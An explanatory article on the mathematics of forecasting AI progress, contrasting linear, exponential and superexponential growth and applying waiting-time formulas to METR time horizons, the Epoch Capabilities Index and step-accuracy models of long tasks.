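# Linear, Exponential and Faster Growth in Forecasts of AI Progress

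## Level, rate and acceleration

Forecasters of progress in artificial intelligence (AI) often plot a measure of what AI systems have been able to do over time, extend the curve, and read off the date when it crosses a threshold, such as the ability to finish a month-long software project. That date depends on the curve's current level, how fast it is rising, and whether the rise is accelerating. Two forecasters can use the same data and predict dates decades apart because one extends it as a straight line and the other as an exponential.

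In everyday speech, "exponential" often just means fast, and "AI progress is accelerating" may refer to points gained per year or to percentage growth per year. The underlying terms come from calculus and have precise meanings.

### The terms

The level is the value of the measured quantity at a given time. The rate is how much the level changes per unit of time, and the acceleration is how much the rate changes per unit of time. For a car, these are position, speed and acceleration. The growth rate is the rate divided by the level, expressed as a percentage. The doubling time is how long the level takes to double.

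| Term | Formula, for a level L at time t | Unit, if L is in points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Level | L(t) | points |
| Rate | dL/dt | points per year |
| Acceleration | d²L/dt² | points per year per year |
| Growth rate | (dL/dt) / L | percent per year |
| Doubling time | ln 2 / growth rate | years |

The last formula holds for a constant, continuously compounded growth rate. If the level instead rises by a fraction r once a year, the doubling time is ln 2 / ln(1 + r) years, or 7.3 years at 10% a year. Dividing 70 by the percentage gives a quick approximation, in this case 7 years.

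### Two meanings of "a constant rate of improvement"

A claim that AI is improving at a constant or "steady" rate can mean two things. If AI gains a constant amount, say 10 points a year, its level follows a straight line and its acceleration is zero. If it gains a constant percentage, say 10% a year, its level grows exponentially, because each year's gain is 10% of a larger number than the year before.

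Each kind of growth in the table starts at a level of 100. The table also includes a third kind, in which the growth rate itself rises, from 10% in the first year to 11% in the second, and so on.

| Year | Adding 10 a year | Adding 10% a year | Adding 10%, then 11%, then 12%... |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 120 | 121 | 122 |
| 5 | 150 | 161 | 176 |
| 10 | 200 | 259 | 386 |
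| 20 | 300 | 673 | 3,445 |
| 30 | 400 | 1,745 | 66,597 |

All three curves gain exactly 10 in the first year and are within 2% of one another after two years, so someone with slightly noisy measurements couldn't tell them apart at that point. By year 30, the exponential is more than four times as high as the line, and the third curve is 38 times as high as the exponential.

The curves spread apart because their doubling times differ. The line takes 10 years to double from 100 to 200 and then 20 years to double again, because a gain of 10 is a shrinking share of a growing level (10% in the first year, 2.6% in the thirtieth). The exponential doubles every 7.3 years. The third curve starts at that same pace, but by year 30 it is growing at 39% a year, doubling about every 2.1 years. Growth is superexponential when its percentage growth rate keeps rising, so that its doubling time keeps shrinking.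 Such growth need not reach infinity at a finite date, and the third column never does. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls superexponential growth without such a vertical asymptote an important and neglected class.

### Reading a logarithmic axis

Equal distances on a logarithmic axis stand for equal ratios, rather than equal amounts as on an ordinary axis. The gap between 10 and 100 is as wide as the gap between 100 and 1,000, an example from *Logarithmic versus Linear Visualizations of COVID-19 Cases Do Not Affect Citizens' Support*. An exponential multiplies by the same factor every year, so it plots as a straight line. The slope of the line is the growth rate, and a bend means that the rate is changing, which is why MeasuringWorth, a website of historical economic data, recommends such graphs for long series.

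When the table is plotted on a logarithmic scale, with one unit of height for each factor of ten, the exponential climbs 0.41 units every decade. The curve that adds 10 points a year climbs 0.30 units in the first decade, then 0.18, then 0.12, so it flattens even though it still gains the same number of points each year. The third curve climbs 0.59, 0.95 and 1.29 units, so it bends upward. With base-2 logarithms, the slope is the number of doublings per year.

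The small tick marks on a logarithmic axis are easy to misread. Between 10 and 100 they usually mark 20, 30, 40 and so on, and they get closer together toward the top, so the point halfway up is about 32, not 55. *Is my visualization better than yours?* describes an experiment in which participants read these ticks as if the axis were linear.

### Why a positive third derivative proves nothing

Whether growth is accelerating depends on the scale. Growth accelerates on a raw scale if the yearly gains get bigger, and on a logarithmic scale if the yearly percentage gains do. Exponential growth therefore accelerates on a raw scale, where it appears as a curve, but not on a logarithmic scale, where it appears as a straight line.

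An increasing acceleration does not show that growth is faster than exponential, because a plain exponential has one too. At 10% growth a year, the levels run 100, 110, 121, 133.1, 146.41. The yearly gains are 10, 11, 12.1 and 13.31. The changes in those gains are 1, 1.1 and 1.21, and the changes in those changes are 0.1 and 0.11. Every row is positive and grows by 10% a year, however many times we take differences. Likewise, the nth derivative of e^(gt) is gⁿ·e^(gt), which is positive for every n when g is positive.

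The test that works is the second derivative of the logarithm:

d²(ln L)/dt² = L″/L − (L′/L)²

Here L′ is the rate and L″ the acceleration, both on the raw scale. The expression is positive when the acceleration divided by the level exceeds the square of the growth rate, L′/L. For an exponential, the two terms are equal and the expression is zero.

David Orban's *Jolting Technologies* (2025) bases a hypothesis about AI on a different definition of superexponential growth, which requires only a positive third derivative, or "jolt". The paper explicitly distinguishes this from the colloquial sense of faster than exponential. By this definition, a savings account at a fixed interest rate grows superexponentially. So does t³, although its growth rate, 3/t, keeps falling and each doubling takes longer than the one before. The paper gives t·e^(kt) as a different form of superexponential growth,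 but that function's growth rate, k + 1/t, also falls.

Orban concedes that a positive third derivative doesn't guarantee shrinking doubling times, but he calls it necessary. Strictly, it isn't, because the third derivative can be negative for a while when the growth rate is still rising but that rise is slowing quickly. He also proposes a dimensionless version of the jolt, L‴·L / (L′·L″), where L‴ is the third derivative. This equals exactly 1 for any exponential, so a cutoff of 1 would at least exclude plain exponentials. But his stated criterion for a "jolting regime" requires only that the third derivative, divided by the level, stay above zero.

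The paper contains no real AI data. Orban tested his detection method on synthetic curves, where it caught 95% of the jolts with 5% false alarms at low noise, and 85% with 15% false alarms at high noise. He says that empirical validation is still to come. A few days after publishing, he announced on his website, Jolting Technologies (2025), that the validation had arrived, because the research group METR had reported that the doubling time of its measure of AI ability had dropped from seven months to four. Such a drop, if it is real, is evidence of superexponential growth in the usual sense, because it makes the curve bend upward on a logarithmic axis. Orban's own criterion does not require a drop, since a constant doubling time of seven months would also have met it.

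### The time horizon

METR, a research non-profit, rates AI systems by the length of the tasks they can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced this measure, called the time horizon. An AI's time horizon is how long a task takes a skilled human when the AI has a stated probability, usually 50%, of completing it.

METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and times them on self-contained tasks that a computer can score. The original set had 170 tasks. The shortest take seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. A mid-length task, writing a program that converts data from one format to another by working out the rules from examples, takes 56 minutes. A long one, speeding up a trading simulator by writing custom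 code for a graphics chip, takes eight hours. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, so times of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, count 228 tasks in the current set, typically with about four timed attempts each. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable timings and used a value supplied by an expert instead.

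Then METR runs each AI on the same tasks, inside a program that gives it tools and lets it work through many steps. The AI gets several tries at each task, typically eight according to METR (2026), and each try counts as a pass or a fail. Longer tasks tend to go worse, and METR fits a curve to the decline:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

Here p is the probability of success, t is the length of the task in human time, and h and β are two numbers that METR estimates separately for each AI. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β sets how sharply success falls around that point. For an AI with a one-hour horizon and a β of 0.86, using natural logarithms, the predicted success rate is 80% on 12-minute tasks, 50% on one-hour tasks and 20% on five-hour tasks. The fivefold gap between the 50% and 80% horizons is about what Kwa and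 colleagues found for real systems, whose gaps ranged from fourfold to sixfold.

The formula uses the logarithm of task length, so going from 10 minutes to 20 lowers an AI's odds of success by the same factor as going from one hour to two. Nguyen and Fithian dispute that assumption for part of the range of task lengths.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon describes how hard the task is, not how long the AI works on its own. On tasks they complete, AI agents are typically several times faster than people. The "50%" is a success rate across tasks, not the chance of success on each one. METR gives the example of GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on roughly a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results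 on the rest.

METR uses release dates only after these curves have been fitted. It plots the horizons against release date and fits a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon. The slope of that line gives a doubling time, which Kwa and colleagues put at 207 days for 2019 to 2025, or growth by a factor of about 3.4 a year.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research organisation Epoch AI instead combines many existing benchmarks, which are standard sets of problems scored from 0% to 100%, into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). A single benchmark is useful only for a while, because early models all score near zero and later ones all score near the top. Epoch AI's *Overview* lists 41 benchmarks in the index and explains how the index combines them. Where the same models have taken two benchmarks, their scores show which is harder, and a chain of such overlaps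 allows comparison between models that have never taken the same test.

The statistics come from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different exams. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the basic model:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the capability of the AI model, D is the difficulty of the benchmark and α is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how wide a range of models the benchmark can usefully separate. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty, WeirdML with a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI with a slope of 0.21. A model needs about 35 more ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, and about 13 more on ARC-AGI. Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes at once, using only benchmark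 scores, not release dates or computing power.

This is nearly the same formula as METR's, with one large difference. METR knows how long each task takes a person, so its scale is in minutes and hours. Epoch AI has no independent measure of difficulty and has to infer it from the scores, so its scale has no fixed zero or unit. Ho and colleagues note that every predicted score stays the same if one adds a constant to all the capabilities and difficulties, since only the difference C − D matters, or if one divides them all by some factor and multiplies the slopes by it.

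Someone has to choose the scale's zero and unit. Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, to 0 and its slope to 1, and GPT-5 scored 2.65 on that scale. For the published index, Epoch AI instead fixes Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

This limits which of the terms defined above apply to the index. A rise from 130 to 150 looks like a gain of 15%, but if 100 were added to every score, which the data permit, the same rise would be from 230 to 250, a gain of 9%. A growth rate or doubling time for the ECI would therefore depend on Epoch AI's choice of zero and would not measure AI progress. The time horizon doesn't have this problem, because its zero is not arbitrary and a doubling is the same in any unit of time. For the ECI, the usable quantities are the rate, which Epoch AI accordingly states in points per year, and whether that rate is rising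 or falling.

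## How the shape of a curve sets the date a threshold is reached

To estimate when a threshold will be reached, a forecaster needs a starting level, the threshold, and an assumption about how the level will grow between them. METR's time horizon suits this calculation better than the ECI, which has no meaningful doubling time.

METR put the 50% time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, at 11 hours 59 minutes. If the threshold is a software task that takes a person one working month, which Kwa and colleagues count as 167 hours, the remaining gap is 155 hours, or 3.8 doublings. A linear forecast assumes the horizon grows by a fixed number of hours each year, while an exponential forecast assumes it doubles at a fixed interval, so they give very different dates.

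### A straight line

If the level L rises by a constant amount r each year, then after T years it is L + rT. Setting that equal to the threshold θ gives the waiting time:

T = (θ − L) / r

One way to get the rate is to compare Opus 4.6 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released 346 days earlier and whose horizon METR (2026) estimated at 60 minutes. The horizon grew by 11 hours in that time, or 11.6 hours a year. At that rate, the remaining 155 hours would take about 13 years, until 2039.

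The two values aren't strictly comparable, because METR calculated the 60 minutes in January 2026 and on 3 March corrected a mistake that had made its fitted success curves too shallow. According to METR, the correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier ones. Changing Sonnet's value by 20%, or 12 minutes, changes the line's rate by less than 2%.

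The line has a worse problem when extended backwards. It hits zero in late January 2025, and it gives the first GPT-4, from March 2023, a time horizon of about minus 22 hours, while METR's estimate is 3.5 minutes. When METR compared several curves on models from 2019 to March 2025, an exponential fitted much better than a straight line.

### A constant doubling time

If the level doubles every D days, then after T days it is L·2^(T/D). Setting that equal to the threshold and taking base-2 logarithms gives:

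T = D · log₂(θ / L)

The logarithm is the number of doublings still to go, so the wait is that number times the length of each doubling.

The increase from one hour to 12 hours between the same two models is 3.6 doublings, so if growth was exponential, each doubling took about 97 days. At that pace, the 3.8 further doublings needed to reach the threshold take 367 days, until February 2027. A straight line through the same two points reaches the threshold 12 years later than that.

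A doubling time estimated from only two points is unreliable, and METR fits its trends to more models than that. Its January 2026 estimates of the doubling time are 89 days for models released since 2024, 131 days for those since 2023, and 196 days for those since 2019. Press accounts of METR's chart often give four months, or about 122 days. Reaching the threshold takes 3.8 doublings, so the wait would be about 340 days if the doubling time is 89 days, 460 days if it is four months, and 745 days if it is 196 days.

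### Doublings that get shorter

Suppose instead that each doubling takes a fraction a less time than the one before, an assumption that the forecasters behind the *AI 2027* scenario also used. The first doubling takes D, the second D(1 − a), the third D(1 − a)², and so on. Call the sum of the first n doublings T. Multiplying every term by (1 − a) shifts the series along by one place, so subtracting the shifted series from the original cancels everything except the first term and the one after the last:

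aT = D − D(1 − a)ⁿ

T = D(1 − (1 − a)ⁿ) / a

If the first doubling takes 122 days and each later one is 10% shorter, the first three take 122, 110 and 99 days. The 3.8 doublings needed to reach the threshold take about 400 days, only two months less than with a constant doubling time, because the shortening has had little time to add up. The effect is much larger for remote thresholds. As the number of doublings n grows, (1 − a)ⁿ goes to zero, so the wait can never exceed D/a, where D is the first doubling time and a is the fraction by which each later one shortens. Here that limit is 1,220 days, however high the threshold.

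### A ceiling

On a logistic curve the level starts out growing almost exponentially, then slows and flattens below a ceiling K:

L(t) = K / (1 + e^(−g(t − t₀)))

Here g is the early growth rate and t₀ is the time at which the level is half the ceiling. Rearranging the formula shows that the level divided by the room left above it, L/(K − L), equals e^(g(t − t₀)). That ratio grows exponentially all the way up, even as the level itself flattens. The waiting time is therefore the number of times the ratio has to double, multiplied by the early doubling time D = ln 2 / g:

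T = D · log₂(θ / L) + D · log₂((K − L) / (K − θ))

The first term is the wait under exponential growth. The second is the delay the ceiling adds, which gets longer as the ceiling gets closer to the threshold. The one-month threshold is 167 hours. With an early doubling time of 122 days, a ceiling ten times that high (1,670 hours) delays the date by only 17 days. A ceiling of 334 hours delays it by about four months, one of 200 hours by ten months, and one of 170 hours by almost two years. If the ceiling is 167 hours or lower, the formula has no solution because the curve never reaches the threshold.

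METR doesn't fit a logistic curve to time horizons, because it has seen no sign of the growth slowing. The early part of a logistic looks like an exponential, so small differences in the data can produce very different estimates of the ceiling.

The table below shows the waits the formulas give when applied to Opus 4.6. The last column shows the horizon each curve implies for early September 2026, 210 days after the start.

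| Shape | Assumption | Wait for 167 hours | Arrival | Horizon in September 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Straight line | 11.6 hours a year | 13 years | 2039 | 19 hours |
| Exponential | doubling every 196 days | 745 days | February 2028 | 25 hours |
| Exponential | doubling every 122 days | 460 days | May 2027 | 40 hours |
| Exponential | doubling every 89 days | 340 days | January 2027 | 62 hours |
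| Shrinking doublings | 122 days, then 10% shorter each time | 400 days | March 2027 | 42 hours |
| Logistic | 122 days at first, ceiling of 200 hours | 770 days | March 2028 | 35 hours |

A newer measurement allows a rough check. On 20 November 2026, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. The same report puts the doubling time at roughly 3.6 months.

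If "about a work week" means a 50% horizon of around 40 hours, dated to early September, when OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, then the straight line predicted half that horizon and the exponential with 122-day doublings was almost exactly right. The curve with shrinking doubling times and the logistic curve were nearly as close, at 42 and 35 hours, but they reach a working month a year apart. METR's measurements are much too coarse to distinguish 35 hours from 42. The comparison also mixes two sets of tasks, because the November update added tasks far longer than the ones METR had used for Opus 4.6.

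### Why acceleration matters more the further one looks

Suppose a quantity rises at a rate v, and the rate itself increases by k per year. After t years the rate is v + kt, so the average rate over the period is v + ½kt. Multiplying by t gives the total gain:

gain = vt + ½kt²

A forecaster who extends today's rate of progress leaves out the effect of any change in that rate. If the rate changes steadily, looking twice as far ahead makes the resulting error four times as large.

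On the logarithmic scale, the gain is a number of doublings. A doubling time of 122 days is 3 doublings a year. Suppose that pace rises steadily over three years to 6 doublings a year.

| Years ahead | Doublings at a steady 3 a year | Doublings with the pace rising | Factor missed by ignoring the rise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3 | 3.5 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 6 | 8 | 4 |
| 3 | 9 | 13.5 | 23 |
| 5 | 15 | 27.5 | 5,800 |

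After one year the two forecasts differ by a factor of 1.4, which is smaller than the uncertainty in a typical METR measurement. So a forecaster who assumed a steady trend could check it after a year, find that it had held up well, and still be wrong by a factor of 23 two years later.

The rising pace changes dates less than it changes levels, because a steeply rising curve covers a large gap quickly. Solving the equation for t shows that the rising pace brings the one-month threshold forward from 460 days to about 390. For tasks that take a working year, which are 7.4 doublings away from Opus 4.6, it shortens a wait of two and a half years by seven months.

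A slowdown delays the date a threshold is reached by more than an equal speedup brings it forward. If the pace of 3 doublings a year falls by 1 each year, the horizon reaches one month 200 days later. If the pace rises by 1 each year, it gets there only 70 days earlier. In the slowdown case, the pace falls to zero after three years. The horizon has then doubled only 4.5 times, to about 270 hours, and it never reaches year-long tasks. A forecaster who thinks the trend is as likely to speed up as to slow down should therefore leave a wider margin after the date than before it.

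The same arithmetic explains why a straight line approximates a plain exponential so poorly, since the exponential accelerates on the raw scale. At 12 hours and 3 doublings a year, the horizon is rising by 25 hours a year, and that rate is increasing by 52 hours a year per year. Using only the current rate gives a wait of 6.2 years for the one-month threshold. Including the acceleration cuts it to 2.0 years. The exponential actually reaches the threshold in 1.3 years, and the remaining gap comes from the third and higher derivatives.

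### Which errors move the date most

The exponential formula can also be written T = D(log₂ θ − log₂ L). Each factor of two by which the threshold or the current level is wrong moves the date by one doubling time, however far away the date was. An error in the doubling time scales the whole wait in proportion. On a straight line, an error in the rate also scales the whole wait, but an error in the threshold or the current level moves the date by the size of the error in hours, divided by the rate. Three changes to the Opus 4.6 example show the difference.

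| Change | Exponential, 122-day doublings | Straight line, 11.6 hours a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 460 days | 13.3 years |
| Threshold ten times higher | 870 days | 143 years |
| Starting level half as high, same pace | 585 days | 13.9 years |
| Pace 10% slower (doubling time 10% longer, or 10% fewer hours a year) | 510 days | 14.8 years |

Raising the threshold tenfold adds 3.3 doublings to the exponential forecast, a little over a year, but makes the wait under linear growth more than ten times as long. People who expect linear growth therefore need to define the threshold more precisely than people who expect exponential growth.

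Thresholds are often this vague. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes people who are new to the project. When Kwa and colleagues gave outside contractors some of METR's own software issues to fix, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. If "a month of work" means a month for someone who already knows the project, the threshold on METR's scale is therefore 5 to 18 times higher. A curve with 122-day doublings reaches this higher threshold nine to seventeen months later, while the straight line doesn't reach it until 71 to 258 years from the start.

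The starting level is uncertain too. METR had no tasks longer than 30 hours, and its confidence intervals often span a factor of two in both directions. A factor of two is one doubling, so it moves the date the horizon reaches one month by 122 days either way. Leaving out the roughly 15% of tasks that are public cuts Opus 4.6's horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, which delays that date by 90 days. METR traced the drop almost entirely to a few machine-learning tasks on which the model had done especially well.

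Doubling times have held up better under this kind of testing. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis on the forum LessWrong, reworked the human timings to allow for failed attempts and for tasks with few or no successful ones. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves were less stable, and a systematic error as large as the typical spread between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 up or down. In the Opus 4.6 example, a 10% error in the doubling time moves the threshold date by 46 days, while an error of a factor of 2.3 in the horizon moves it by 147 days.

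Many errors affect all models alike. If METR's human timings were all double their true values, every horizon would also be doubled, and the line through them would keep its slope. Similarly, Kwa and colleagues were more confident in their trend than in any single model's horizon because a batch of unusually easy or hard tasks shifts all the models together. An error that grows with task length, however, can change the slope. ErnestScribbler raises one such possibility, that METR's harder tasks went to stronger people, but could not test it without more data.

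For distant thresholds, an error in the doubling time matters more than an error in the level, because its effect on the date grows with every doubling while the effect of an error in the level stays the same. A 10% error in the doubling time shifts the date as much as a 2.3-fold error in the level after about 12 doublings, when the horizon would be around 25 working years. In practice, the largest disagreement over the doubling time comes from the choice of period. Using the trend since 2024 instead of the trend since 2019 moves the date of a one-month horizon by more than a year, even though that threshold is less than four doublings away.

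### The one-month extrapolation of 2025

Kwa and colleagues published the best-known forecast of this kind in March 2025. They chose a one-month horizon as the threshold partly because new employees tend to start producing value after about a month, so an AI with that horizon might be able to learn the context of a job as a new hire does. They also cited Richard Ngo's argument that an AI able to outperform most knowledgeable people given a month could write large applications and found companies. Their forecast covered only software tasks.

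Extending the exponential trend gave a central estimate of mid-2029. The paper's introduction gave a range of mid-2028 to mid-2031, while its discussion gave mid-2028 to mid-2030. If the faster trend of 2024 and 2025 continued, the threshold would be reached in 2027 or even late 2026, but Kwa and colleagues had little confidence in that trend because it was based on seven models.

The waiting-time formula roughly reproduces their central date. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had a horizon of 110 minutes, which is 6.5 doublings short of 167 hours. At 207 days per doubling, the horizon would reach 167 hours at the end of 2028. Their estimate is half a year later, probably because they extended the fitted line, and o3 lay above it.

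Kwa and colleagues calculated the range by perturbing their data 10,000 times for each source of error and recalculating the date. They varied the tasks, the models, the repeated runs, the human timings and the statistical settings. This measures how precisely the data determine an exponential trend. It leaves out the possibilities that the trend would change or that the tasks poorly represent real work, to which they attributed most of their uncertainty.

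The trend changed, or at least progress over the following year ran well ahead of it. Horizons grew about sixfold in the nine months after the paper, according to METR (2026), while a doubling time of 207 days would have multiplied them by only 2.5. In early 2026 a METR staff member wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that the 2019 to 2025 trend had implied a leading horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours that February.

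The central forecast of a working-month horizon in mid-2029, with a doubling every 207 days, implied a horizon of about 5 hours in September 2026. The 40-hour work week reported in November is nearly three doublings longer. Even if growth returned to the old pace of 207 days per doubling, the horizon would need only two more doublings from September 2026 to reach a working month in November 2027, before the start of the original range. If it doubled every 3.6 months, it would reach a working month in April 2027.

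It is disputed whether such a date would mean much outside METR's tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising MIT Technology Review, reports that models in the November update still did poorly on work that required judgment. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses OpenAI and Google data to argue that AI handles far shorter tasks in real research than METR's chart suggests, and that the gap is widening.

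*Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) provides figures for redoing the calculation. Between March and October 2026, the estimated success rate of OpenAI's agents rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting METR's success curve to these percentages, with the geometric midpoint of each range as the task length, gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. This is a crude estimate from four numbers, and the March horizon is shorter than any task in either range. Taken at face value, the estimate implies that the horizon doubles every five months and needs 6.2 more doublings to reach the one-month threshold, which puts the date in spring 2029. That is two years later than the April 2027 date, mostly because the horizon starts at 2 hours instead of 40, and partly because it doubles more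 slowly.

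## How steady gains in reliability multiply the length of task an AI can finish

METR's time horizons have grown exponentially, while scores on tests of short questions can look as if they are levelling off. The two trends are compatible because a long task consists of many steps. When an AI becomes slightly less likely to make a mistake at each step, it can complete many more steps in a row without an error.

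### Step accuracy and task length

Suppose a task has n steps and an AI gets each one right with probability p, however the other steps went. If a single mistake ruins the task, the chance of finishing is pⁿ. Setting that equal to a required success rate s and taking logarithms gives the longest task the AI can finish at that rate:

n = ln s / ln p

| Accuracy per step | Errors per 1,000 steps | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success |
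| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 96% | 40 | 17 | 5 |
| 97% | 30 | 23 | 7 |
| 98% | 20 | 34 | 11 |
| 99% | 10 | 69 | 22 |
| 99.9% | 1 | 693 | 223 |

When accuracy is high, −ln p is almost equal to the error rate, 1 − p. The task length at 50% success is therefore about 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the length. Raising accuracy from 99% to 99.9%, a gain of less than one percentage point, removes nine out of ten errors and makes the length ten times greater.

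A "steady" improvement in accuracy can mean equal gains in percentage points or equal percentage cuts in the error rate, and the two have very different effects on the length of task an AI can finish.

| Year | Accuracy, adding one point a year | Steps at 50% success | Accuracy, halving errors each year | Steps at 50% success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 96% | 17 | 96% | 17 |
| 1 | 97% | 23 | 98% | 34 |
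| 2 | 98% | 34 | 99% | 69 |
| 3 | 99% | 69 | 99.5% | 138 |
| 4 | 100% | no limit | 99.75% | 277 |

If the error rate halves every year, the length of task an AI can finish doubles every year, which is exponential growth. If accuracy instead rises by one percentage point a year from 96%, growth is hyperbolic: the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one, the third takes half a year, and the length becomes infinite in year four, when the error rate reaches zero. Close to 100% accuracy, constant gains in percentage points are a much more aggressive assumption than exponential growth, even though they sound modest.

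As task length grows exponentially, the gains in step accuracy shrink, in this example from 2 percentage points to 1, then a half, then a quarter. On a test of single steps, this looks like stagnation. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) show in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that for the length at 50% success to double at regular intervals, starting from one step, step accuracy has to be 2^(−1/2^t) after t doublings. That gives 50%, 71%, 84%, 92%, 96%, 98% and 99%, with each gain smaller than the last.

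The formula doesn't explain why errors should halve at regular intervals. A 2026 forum post, *A slightly mechanistic theory for exponentially increasing...*, infers from METR's trend that if horizons are growing exponentially, the chance of failing at each subtask must be shrinking exponentially. The post interprets that chance as the share of subtasks in a field that an AI can't yet do. Its explanation, offered as an uncertain guess, is that this share shrinks because developers keep training on exponentially more data. Without independent measurements of subtask errors, the argument replaces an unexplained growth in horizons with an unexplained fall in errors.

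### An experiment on execution

The formula assumes that accuracy is the same at every step and that the AI never recovers from a mistake. Sinha and colleagues point out that Yann LeCun, a well-known sceptic of language models, made similar assumptions in a 2023 slide deck, which includes a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". The same arithmetic can support pessimism about long tasks or optimism about small gains in accuracy.

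Sinha and colleagues designed a task in which only execution could go wrong, to see how accuracy behaves over many steps. They gave language models a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model received one or more words, looked up their numbers, added them to a running total and reported the new total. The task required no outside knowledge, because the dictionary was in the conversation, and no planning, because the words determined what to look up.

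The first test gave seven models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families one word per turn and required them to answer without writing out any working. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns even the best, Qwen3-32B, had gone wrong in more than half of its runs. Larger models stayed accurate for considerably more turns than smaller ones, a difference that would not have shown up in a test of the first turn alone. The models made almost no errors when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add pairs of numbers. Their errors came from having to keep a running total while looking numbers up.

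Accuracy also fell over successive turns, contrary to the formula. This could have been because the conversation was getting longer or because it was filling up with the model's own mistakes. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the earlier answers so that a chosen share was wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Even with an error-free history, accuracy was below its starting value, so length alone did some harm. Accuracy fell further as they planted more errors.

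They call this second effect self-conditioning. They suspect it comes from training models to predict the most likely continuation of a text, since a text full of errors is likely to continue with more errors. Making the models bigger didn't remove the effect. Models with more than 200 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training) were almost perfect at turn 100 after a history with no errors, but they got worse as the planted errors increased.

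Versions of Qwen3 with extra training to think a problem through before answering were just as accurate at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because the extra training rewards correct answers over likely continuations. It may also be because the set-up deleted the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model approached each turn afresh. At least on this task, earlier mistakes undermine the constant-accuracy assumption much less for reasoning models than for the others.

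Self-conditioning may also affect more realistic work. Sinha and colleagues read other researchers' notes on failed runs in three tests of AI agents and judged that roughly 20%, 33% and 48% of the failures resembled self-conditioning. They acknowledge that deciding which steps were correct in such tasks is subjective.

In their last experiment, they put all the words into a single turn and searched for the largest number of words a model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without reasoning, no model got past six. With reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120, Grok 4 managed 384, Claude 4 Sonnet managed 432 and GPT-5 managed 2,176. If the steps were independent, these lengths would imply an accuracy per step of 99.81% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 99.99% for GPT-5. A gap in accuracy of less than a fifth of a percentage point would then explain the 18-fold difference in length between the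 two models.

These were leading models in 2025, but adding numbers is very different from running a software project. Real tasks often have several correct routes and let an AI undo its mistakes, and the scoring here doesn't account for either. Sinha and colleagues describe improvement on their task as necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks.

### The time horizon as a half-life

Nobody can count the steps in a typical software project, so applying this argument to METR's data means measuring length in human time instead. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, does so with the simplest model from survival analysis, the statistics of how long things last. The central quantity is the hazard, which is the chance of failing in the next moment for an AI that has got that far. Ord assumes that the hazard is the same for every minute a human would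 need for the task. The probability of success p then falls exponentially with the task's length t:

p = 2^(−t/h)

Here h is the 50% time horizon, and it works like the half-life of a radioactive atom. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An AI with a 50% chance of completing an eight-hour task has only a 25% chance of completing two in a row, so its 50% time horizon is not 16 hours. Dividing the work differently doesn't change the total risk, which is the same for six ten-minute tasks as for one hour-long task.

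Under this model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which has a one-hour horizon, has a 50% chance of completing each hour of human work, and Claude Opus 4.6, which has a 12-hour horizon, has a 94% chance. A horizon of one working month (167 hours) requires a 99.6% chance. Hourly reliability rose by 44 percentage points over the 3.6 doublings in horizon between the two Claude models, and would need to rise by only 5 more for the next 3.8 doublings.

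The model also predicts horizons at other success rates. The 80% horizon should be ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 = 0.32 times the 50% horizon, or about a third, the same ratio as in the table of steps. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR measured an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of about a quarter, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. The model also explains why the two horizons had nearly identical doubling times, 213 and 212 days in the version of METR's paper he used. If the hazard halves every seven months, the horizon at every success rate doubles in the same time.

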